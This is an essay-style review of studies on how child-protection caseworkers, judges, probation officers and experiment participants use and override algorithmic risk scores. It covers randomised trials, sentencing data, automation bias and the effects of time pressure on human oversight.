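In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used this difference to estimate the score's effect from about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child in each referral.

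Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to assign more of the cases they pursued to a less intrusive track. The effects were small and faded after the early months, even though staff consulted the score more often over time. They suggest that workers either absorbed the tool's way of assessing risk or learned to disregard it. These explanations have opposite implications for the tool's influence. If the same workers attended morning and afternoon meetings and applied what they had learned in both, the difference between the meetings would shrink while the tool's influence grew.

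The finding that the effect faded is among the less secure. The paper gives no month-by-month estimates. It says it compares the morning-afternoon difference before and after the launch, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The morning and afternoon groups also differed. With the tool in place, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The direction of the reported effects therefore depends heavily on statistical adjustments.

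The screen also showed a coloured risk band next to the score. The paper found that referrals just above the boundary between "high" (orange) and "very high" (red) were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, despite having almost the same estimated risk. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. Some workers may therefore have treated red as an instruction, although the agency had not told them how to respond to any of the bands.

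### Sound judgement or wasted information?

Workers who don't follow a risk score may know something it leaves out, or they may be failing to use good information. How often workers follow scores doesn't show which is true. In both Douglas County and the Grimon and Mills trial, scores had almost no relationship with who was investigated, yet children in the trial did better when workers had the tool.

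There are good reasons for risk scores to be only weakly related to decisions about whether to investigate. The Colorado tools do not include the new allegation, which may determine what the law requires. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a report that does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it, even if the child has a long history.

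A high risk also does not mean that another investigation will help. In the previous year, the agency in the trial had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Suppose one family has a 40% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already visits every week, so a new investigation would reduce the chance only to 39%. Another family has a 10% chance, and an investigation would reduce it to 4% by revealing that a new partner is violent. If the agency can investigate only one family, it prevents more harm by choosing the lower-risk family.

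Haim and Vaithianathan provide the main evidence for the opposite view. In the county they studied, the score predicted removals within two years, whereas staff decisions did not, and they argue that an agency using the score to choose cases would have performed better. But the comparison favours the tool, because its designers built it to predict removal, while workers were deciding whether a report met a legal standard and justified a visit. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, the decision to investigate looks like a wrong prediction. Vaithianathan also led the development of tools of this kind, and her research centre supplied the scores and random assignments for the Grimon and Mills trial.

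The Douglas County transcripts show workers losing useful information. They could learn that an 8 means a risk below 5% without any special knowledge of the family. Teams also examined only the scores they disliked, which local knowledge doesn't explain. A good reason to distrust a 19, such as an out-of-date history, could also be a reason to distrust a 2 that supports the team's decision.

On balance, the evidence that workers have useful knowledge is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial with outcomes recorded outside the agency. In that trial, teams with the score probably protected children better than teams without it, even counting the cases where they departed from the score. The trial does not show that each departure was right. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had followed the score alone or had to investigate everyone above a threshold.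 Workers using the score as advice did better than either alternative, but these results are simulated because legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing an algorithm without human judgement.

The score may have seemed more useful in the trial than in Douglas County partly because workers saw it earlier. In the trial, they heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated, so the score could direct their attention to parts of the file. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after forming a view and mainly used it to check that view. Neither study varied the order, and showing a score early could also make people rely on it too much.

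Both arrangements depend on a group having time to talk. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan describe, a team has an hour for up to four referrals, or 15 minutes each if it sees all four. Staff can move leftover referrals to a later meeting on quiet days, but on busy days the agency must decide every referral before the day ends, and the lead supervisor decides the remaining ones alone.

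## How do judges, probation officers and prison staff use risk scores?

Unlike a child-protection team, which can discuss a referral before anyone decides, a judge usually decides alone and can reject a risk score without having to persuade a colleague. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools to inform pretrial decisions.

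### Early changes that wore off

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the effects. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed hearings and offences before trial also increased. Over time, judges returned to their previous habits. After allowing for regional differences in trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention.

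The change wore off even faster in Travis County, Texas, which introduced its policy overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and just after the switch. Judges granted 6.5% more bonds that required no money, and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent offending before trial did not increase, although the study found some signs that non-violent offending did.

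Haim and Vaithianathan suggested that a similar effect in child protection might have faded because workers had absorbed the tool's way of assessing risk. That explanation doesn't fit Kentucky well, because the judges there went back to their old way of setting bail, and they would have kept to the new one if they had absorbed the tool's approach.

Liu and colleagues point out, however, that risk tools are often introduced together with other reforms, which makes it hard to tell from before-and-after comparisons how much of a change the tool caused. They add that officials who disagree with a reform's goals may ignore the tool.

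### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime, which would require more prison beds. To free some, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders from jail or prison and built a risk tool to select them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies what happened after the tool went statewide in July 2002.

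The tool covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet. If the score falls below a cut-off chosen to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, they tick a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The judge can find the score further back in the papers, but not the probability of reoffending.

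Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tick affected sentences by comparing defendants just on either side of the cut-off. These defendants are nearly alike except that only those below it get the tick, so any sudden change in sentences there is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

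Even so, judges followed only 44% of the tool's recommendations. They also diverted 16% of defendants who had no tick. Part of the reason judges didn't follow more recommendations may be that some counties have no alternative to offer, such as mental-health treatment. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that do.

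The judges also differed greatly in their views of the tool. In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered its results, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics". Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, likewise found that judges were divided about risk assessment and that its use varied widely. Prosecutors also influence sentences, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecution and defense often agree on the sentence before the judge approves it.

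The state did not get the reduction in imprisonment it wanted. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after its introduction. Across about 64,600 cases, the chance of incarceration rose by one percentage point or less, which is within the margin of error, according to the appendix to their published study. Reoffending did not fall either. In the 2019 version of the study, they found a statistically significant rise of about one point, but the estimate loses significance in some later checks. In the version published in 2024, they concluded that there were no detectable gains in public safety.

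The tool only recommended leniency, yet the incarceration rate did not change. Judges became more lenient with people below the cut-off and harsher with people above it. They apparently treated the absence of a tick as advice to be harsher, although the state had given no such advice.

The tool was also weak, so a judge who gave its score little weight lost little information. Its AUC was 0.579, well below the average of 0.67 for police tools. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with far more information, and its AUC was still only 0.591. They suggest the people assessed were too similar to rank easily.

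### Young defendants and the price of strict adherence

Age counts heavily in the Virginia score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult adds only nine. But many courts treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are more impulsive and may be less to blame.

Virginia's judges kept to that tradition. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, whether or not they had the tick. Even so, introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12%, both relative to older defendants.

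Stevenson and Doleac then simulated courts that always followed the tool, and found that judges' discretion had prevented most of the increase in punishment for young defendants. In the 2019 version, full compliance would have raised incarceration of people under 23 by 15 points relative to older defendants, instead of four, and lengthened their relative sentences by roughly half (the paper gives both 45% and 53%).

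The simulated reduction in the number of people incarcerated under strict adherence depends on how adherence is defined. The guidelines would have sent some low-risk defendants to prison for more than a year, and diverting them could mean either probation or a shorter stay in jail. The appendix to the published study reports results for four definitions. The last two also give every higher-risk defendant the average sentence that judges imposed on people with the same score and guideline recommendation. The table converts the appendix's changes in sentence length from a logarithmic scale to percentages.

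| Low-risk defendants | Higher-risk defendants | Change in share incarcerated | Change in typical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is locked up | As judges decided | −19 points | −40% |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison; otherwise nobody is locked up | As judges decided | −7 points | −12% |
| Same as the row above | Average sentence | +5 points | −20% |
| Nobody is locked up | Average sentence | −7 points | −51% |

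The five-point rise in the third row probably comes from the averaging. Judges let some higher-risk defendants avoid jail, but the simulation gives everyone in that group an average sentence, which is always above zero, so they all spend at least a short time locked up. Sentences get shorter in all four versions. A legislature that wanted fewer people in prison could therefore have got closer to its goal by binding the judges, but it would have treated young people much more harshly. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), notes that reoffending also rose slightly in the simulations.

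### The score as cover

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in 2001. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing, so the tool could only make recommendations harsher. Defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Overall, however, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be locked up and their sentences fell by about 24%, the opposite of what the state intended.

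Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely explanation is that judges fear blame. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. When the score is low, the judge can point to it as a second opinion if the person reoffends. The same fear discourages officers from lowering a rating, but here the tool had already given the low rating and the judge only had to agree with it. Stevenson and Doleac based this explanation on interviews and sentencing patterns, and did not test it directly.

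Judges can also use a high score to justify a punitive decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. At pretrial hearings, these judges invoked scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. Doing so eased the pressure to get through high caseloads with limited resources, to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and to follow the law under public scrutiny.

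This is close to selective adherence, but the motive is different. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention may have no particular belief about the defendant and may just need a reason that is quick to give and hard to criticise. The written record would then overstate the score's influence, because the judge would mention the score only when it matched the decision. Interviews can reveal this habit but not how common it is.

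### The randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence on judges comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether they saw a defendant's risk score. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which assigns points for age and criminal history. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, reports that the trial ran for two and a half years and that half of all eligible defendants had an assessment at their first hearing.

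The judge's main choice at that hearing was between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail. The tool gives separate scores for the risk of missing court, a new offence and a new violent offence. A locally chosen formula combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of risk, and recommends one of the two options.

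In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings from the trial's interim data. For the hearings without a score, they worked out afterwards what the tool would have recommended.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see it (943 hearings) | Judge saw it (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
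| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation agreed with it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 1.6 and 9.6 points. At the central estimate, the recommendation changed the outcome of roughly one hearing in 18. Most of the 75% agreement among judges who saw the recommendation would have existed without it, so that figure alone could make judges appear to have relied on the tool more than they did.

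The share of hearings with cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. When judges overrode the recommendation, they were more lenient than the tool about 70% of the time, whereas fear of blame would be expected to make them harsher.

It is hard to tell whether judges made better decisions with the score, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by using the randomisation. Suppose judges see the score for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and *N* defendants in each group would attend court and not offend if given a signature bond. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. If judges give signature bonds to 600 of these people without the score and 610 with it, they impose needless cash bail on *N* − 600 and *N* −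 610 people. They therefore make ten fewer false positives with the score, whatever *N* is. False negatives can be counted directly, since they are people who got a signature bond and then missed court or offended. Adding the difference in false positives to the difference in false negatives shows whether judges made more errors with or without the score, even though the total for each group remains unknown.

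By this measure, the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result held across sex and race. They consider the trial large enough to show that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, though the trial could still have missed a small benefit.

Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. But it found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky.

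Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made, with or without the score, in predicting missed hearings and new violent offences. The main problem was false positives. Some of the recommendations' severity may come from the local formula rather than the scores, since the county chose how much risk to tolerate. The 2020 analysis similarly concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed hearings and new offences.

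These results may differ from those of the Colorado child protection trial, where children did better when teams saw a score, because of what each score added. The Colorado tool summarised a family's history from large public databases, which a team would have struggled to do in a few minutes. The Public Safety Assessment condenses a short criminal record that a judge can often read directly. The Colorado teams also had time to discuss what a score might mean.

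The interim data are not the final results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) have since summarised the final report for Dane County in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The county did not wait for that report before acting, and Clark-Bernhardt's memo announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the summary.

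### Probation officers and prison staff

Judges in these studies often override scores. Probation officers appear to do so less often, and mostly to raise the risk rating. US federal officers who supervise people after conviction use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment and can override its risk band. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found that nearly all overrides were upward and that many concerned sex offenders. The overrides made the ratings worse at predicting who would reoffend.

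Fear of blame would produce that pattern, but so would a legitimate concern about how serious a new offence would be. A man with a sexual conviction may be unlikely to be arrested for any new offence, but the one an officer fears would be far more serious than average. Raising his level makes the rating a poorer guide to the probability of arrest, but it may still be a reasonable use of an officer's time. Closer supervision also affects the evidence, because it can prevent some offences and reveal others.

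In Guay and Parent's study, clinicians did the most harm when they overrode risk scores downward, so neither upward nor downward overrides are consistently the more harmful kind. An agency has to check its own overrides against what happened afterwards.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool, RisCanvi, to assess risks such as violent reoffending and violence inside prison. Staff reportedly depart from its rating in only about 3% of cases. Whatever the reason, changing so few ratings limits how many errors they can correct. If a tool put 20 of every 100 prisoners in the wrong risk band, staff who changed three ratings would leave at least 17 errors uncorrected.

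Some faults are almost impossible to find by reviewing one person at a time. Dutch probation officers have used OxRec, a statistical tool that researchers originally developed from Swedish prisoners' records, and the Dutch justice inspectorate found errors in it. If someone entered the wrong weight for drug use into such a tool, every drug user's score could come out ten points too high. An officer reviewing one drug user's file would find nothing odd about a high score, because most people would expect it. Call workers in Allegheny County could spot their tool's fault because the missing family history was on another screen, but nothing in the officer's file would show that the weight was wrong. To find the error, someone has to recalculate a sample of scores independently, or compare predicted and actual reoffending across many people.

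### Do overrides make decisions worse?

The case against discretion is strongest for pretrial decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated replacing the judges with it. The model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court hearings, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It would also have narrowed racial gaps.

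The study also suggests that judges give too much weight to the current charge. Among high-risk people, they were most likely to release those whose charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did. It applied their general approach without their inconsistency from case to case, which implies that a good part of their error was random variation.

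Angelova and colleagues directly studied overrides by 62 judges. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, and the researchers collected more details from the case files to find out why. Both the better and weaker judges used information outside the score, but only the better judges chose relevant information. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat these findings as suggestive because the study included so few judges.

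Overrides can also add to racial disparity. In Virginia, judges' discretion reduced the score's disparity against young defendants but added to its racial disparity. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline recommendation and judge. The score already rated white defendants low-risk more often, by 11 percentage points, than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Statewide, the tool did not measurably change the racial gap in sentences, but in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

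One reply is that accuracy is the wrong test when a decision has several aims. A sentence also reflects blame, so a judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk accurately but decided that prison would still be unjust. Counting that decision as an error assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent reoffending. This reply is weaker for bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail teenagers to influence bail decisions too. If it does, such studies overstate how badly judges predict risk.

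Another reply, from Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, is that records of rearrest reflect whom the police arrest as well as who offends. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a tool that overstates their risk will look accurate on those records, and a judge who corrects for this will appear to be making mistakes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analysed data on COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, and found that common models increased the racial bias already in the data. They conclude that making such a tool fairer need not make it less accurate at predicting actual offending.

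Their argument weakens the evidence against overrides but doesn't show that overrides help. As they acknowledge, reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, so nobody can check directly whether a judge's correction was right. Their argument also matters less for missed court hearings, which courts record themselves and which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider a more trustworthy outcome. The simulated gains at bail are based mainly on missed hearings.

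Neither reply justifies giving a Black defendant a longer sentence than a white defendant with the same score and the same recommended sentence, unless the cases differ in some way the data do not show. Nor does either justify jailing someone because of an out-of-state address, which predicts almost nothing. Whether an override is defensible depends on the reason for it. If a judge thinks the prediction is wrong, outcomes over many cases can show whether such judgements tend to be right. If the judge accepts the prediction and acts out of mercy, outcomes can't show whether the override was justified, but a court can still check whether defendants of different races receive mercy equally often.

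## Can people catch a tool's mistakes, and what does time pressure do?

Researchers can rarely tell from court and agency records whether an override corrected a mistake, because nobody can see what a detained person would have done if released. In experiments, they avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes, and they can show the same case to some people with a risk score and to others without one. However, most participants are members of the public who earn a few dollars and face no consequences for mistakes.

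### Rating defendants with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model about as accurate as the risk tools American courts use (AUC 0.67).

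Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 if not. If a participant gave a defendant a 40% risk and the defendant stayed out of trouble, the score was 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. Otherwise it was 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Participants earned up to eight cents per estimate, depending on the score.

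| | Average mark | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better with the score than without it, but still worse than the score alone. Only 24% of those who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases, while 64% did worse. On average, seeing the score moved people 61% of the way to it from the estimate made without it. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 50% and the score was 30%, people who saw it would typically answer about 38%.

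Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. However, they had a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them.

In a larger experiment, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested 1,156 people on defendants and 732 on loan applicants, with 40 cases each. They presented the score in five ways, which gave them ten chances across the two tasks to see whether people could judge it:

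| Did it rise with actual accuracy? | Yes | No clear relationship | It fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own estimates | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Rating of the tool's accuracy | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Reliance on the score, case by case | 1 | 6 | 3 |

These results look worse than they are. The profiles contained the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex, so participants had no information like the weapon in Mr X's cell from which to see that a particular score was wrong. Most also never learned how their cases turned out, which makes it hard to judge anyone's accuracy. The marking formula also penalises some predictions because of chance. A score of 40% gets a low mark whenever the defendant reoffends, even if exactly 40% of people like him do.

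About 32% of the defendants in the larger experiment missed court or were arrested again, so someone who answered "30%" every time, without reading any profiles, would have scored about 0.78 on average. People who saw the tool's risk score in its plain form averaged 0.774, and people without it averaged 0.750, the same as answering "50%" every time. Participants therefore lost marks on the base rate as well as on telling one defendant from another.

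The experiments are good evidence about reviewers who have only the information the tool uses. We can infer little from them about the Allegheny call workers, who could open the family history that the faulty score had left out. But an officer with no time to open the file is in much the same position as the participants.

In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, people overrode wrong advice more often than correct advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they still accepted most of the wrong advice.

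### Following the score for some people more than others

In the first of Green and Chen's experiments, race affected how people used the score. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. Participants predicted a higher risk than the score did for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants.

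Part of this came from participants counting the same facts twice. They were more likely to go above the score if a defendant was young or had many earlier arrests and convictions, although the score already reflected these facts. Black defendants had longer records on average. Once Green and Chen controlled for such facts, race no longer had a significant relationship with departures from the score, although it still affected how much a high score raised participants' estimates.

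Seeing a higher score modestly raised the average estimate, by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The gap between the two groups was not quite statistically significant when averaged by defendant. But in the larger experiment, higher scores raised estimates more for Black defendants in all five presentations, and the difference was significant in three.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three Dutch experiments that tested automation bias and selective adherence separately. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, showed no automation bias, because the algorithm's prediction was no more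 persuasive than the expert's.

This test measures only whether people defer more to algorithms than to experts. Someone who accepts nearly everything from both would pass it but would still be poor at catching a risk tool's mistakes. The result does count against the idea that people defer to a machine *because* it is a machine.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment did not find this selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade over time. The civil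 servants may also have guessed the purpose of a survey about ethnicity and algorithms, and the same issue would be harder to spot during a working day.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. The Douglas County caseworkers behaved similarly when they questioned only the scores that contradicted their own judgment. Selten and colleagues point out that such officers can stop some bad advice, but that a fair tool will do little to correct their own bias, because they will reject its advice in just the cases where it would help.

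In an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

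This is some of the most relevant evidence for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the participants were professionals and the advice had a fault that oversight is supposed to catch. But a pattern of bias is hard to see in a handful of applications, since there may be a plausible reason to reject each one. The result supports having someone monitor many decisions at once. It is weaker evidence that an officer would miss a clear error in a single file.

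### How a score changes the decision

Seeing a score may change people's estimate of someone's risk. It may also change how much risk they are willing to accept, which is a matter of policy. To separate the two effects, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divided 2,140 members of the public into groups. Some estimated risk, and others decided whether to detain a defendant or refuse a government home-improvement loan. Within each group, some saw the score. The researchers used the average risk estimate for each case as a stand-in for the beliefs of those making the decisions, because asking them directly would have drawn their attention to risk.

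Seeing the score made people judging defendants weigh risk more heavily when deciding on detention. It cut the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. Virginia's judges changed in a similar way, becoming more lenient with defendants below the tool's cut-off and harsher with those above it.

Seeing the score made people more cautious about loans at every common level of perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, for example, the chance of refusal rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. The score also lowered the average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals, but the refusal rate hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it).

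Green and Chen then simulated decisions in which the score changed people's estimates but not the weight they gave to risk:

| | Only the estimates change | Estimates and weight both change |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in detention | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Detention decisions matching the outcome | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Loans refused | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loan decisions matching the outcome | 75.6% | 70.7% |

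In detention decisions, the extra weight on risk made decisions more accurate as predictions and reduced detention for both races, but more for white defendants. In loan decisions, it cancelled the benefit of better estimates. Whether either change is a mistake depends on the policy's purpose. For example, people who set up a loan programme to help poorer households have already accepted some defaults.

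Participants did not notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed *less* support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. An agency would also have trouble noticing it, because someone can agree with every score and still apply a stricter standard than before.

Green and Chen describe two smaller experiments that had similar results. In one, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and a risk assessment led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In the other, a risk assessment made 340 judges more likely to send a poor defendant to prison and less likely to send a better-off one. Neither experiment could show whether the assessment changed how participants estimated risk or how much risk they would accept, but the second shows that a score can influence professional judges in a simulated case.

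### From the public to professionals

Green and Chen give reasons to expect officials to behave like their participants. Judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people. Financial professionals are more prone than laypeople to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In another study, experts used an algorithm's forecasts less effectively than laypeople did.

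There are also reasons to doubt that results from online experiments apply to real decisions. An officer who misjudges a defendant may face an inquiry, while an online participant loses a few cents. Fear of an inquiry pushes officers towards caution, and no online task reproduces that pressure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that experiments usually present a few relevant facts in a tidy form, whereas a court hears police reports, victims' statements and much that has no bearing on risk. Real decision-makers might therefore gain more from a score than participants do, or might overlook it among the other information.

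The size of the effect is less likely to carry over than its direction. Participants in *Disparate Interactions* gave more weight to the score than to their own judgement, but seeing a recommendation raised Dane County judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Laboratory results also vary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in just 7% of cases. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers randomly given access to software recommending programmes for jobseekers mostly disregarded it.

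The 2021 experiment was also short. It took people about 19 minutes, so it could capture only their early response, whereas Kentucky's judges took much longer to drift back to their old habits. A short experiment also can't show what happens to an officer who has accepted 500 scores without hearing that any was wrong.

In reviews of this research, Green says the vast majority of studies suggest that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools. Both can be right, because a judge who follows few recommendations is not over-relying on the tool but may still be rejecting ones they should follow.

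### Why a hurried reader leans on the cheapest cue

An officer can read a score in a couple of seconds, but reading a file takes perhaps half an hour, and the officer cannot know beforehand whether it contains anything that would change the decision. When time is short, it makes sense to skip whatever takes the most time for each useful fact it supplies, which is usually the file.

People simplify in this way even without a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts. In an older study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

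In court, the easiest cue to use may be the prosecutor's request or the current charge, which the judge hears anyway, rather than the tool's score. As hearings get shorter, a tool could lose influence if its output is at the back of the papers, or gain influence if it puts a red label at the top of the screen.

Leaning on the score is also not always harmful. Take the better of the two hypothetical officers who reviewed 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 100 of them wrong. She corrects 60% of the tool's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. Suppose her caseload doubles, so she reads half the files and accepts the tool's answer in the rest. Compare her with an officer who has no useful information and overrides 30% of all answers, right or wrong, and who also starts to accept half of them unread:

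| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer, all files read | 40% | 95% | 85 |
| Good reviewer, half read | 70% | 97.5% | about 93 |
| Uninformed reviewer, all files read | 70% | 70% | 340 |
| Uninformed reviewer, half read | 85% | 85% | 220 |

Under time pressure, the good reviewer's acceptance of wrong answers rises by 30 points, but her acceptance of right answers rises by only 2.5 because she already accepted most of them. The uninformed reviewer's acceptance of both rises by the same amount, and his decisions improve. Time pressure therefore does the most damage where review was useful. An experiment whose participants know only what is in the score may show that haste is harmless or even helpful, even though it would harm the decisions of an officer with a good file.

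### Experiments with deadlines

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case, and those with more time moved further away from wrong advice. This fits the idea that people start from the tool's answer and need time to adjust it. However, the participants were laypeople, their answers had no consequences, and all the time limits were short.

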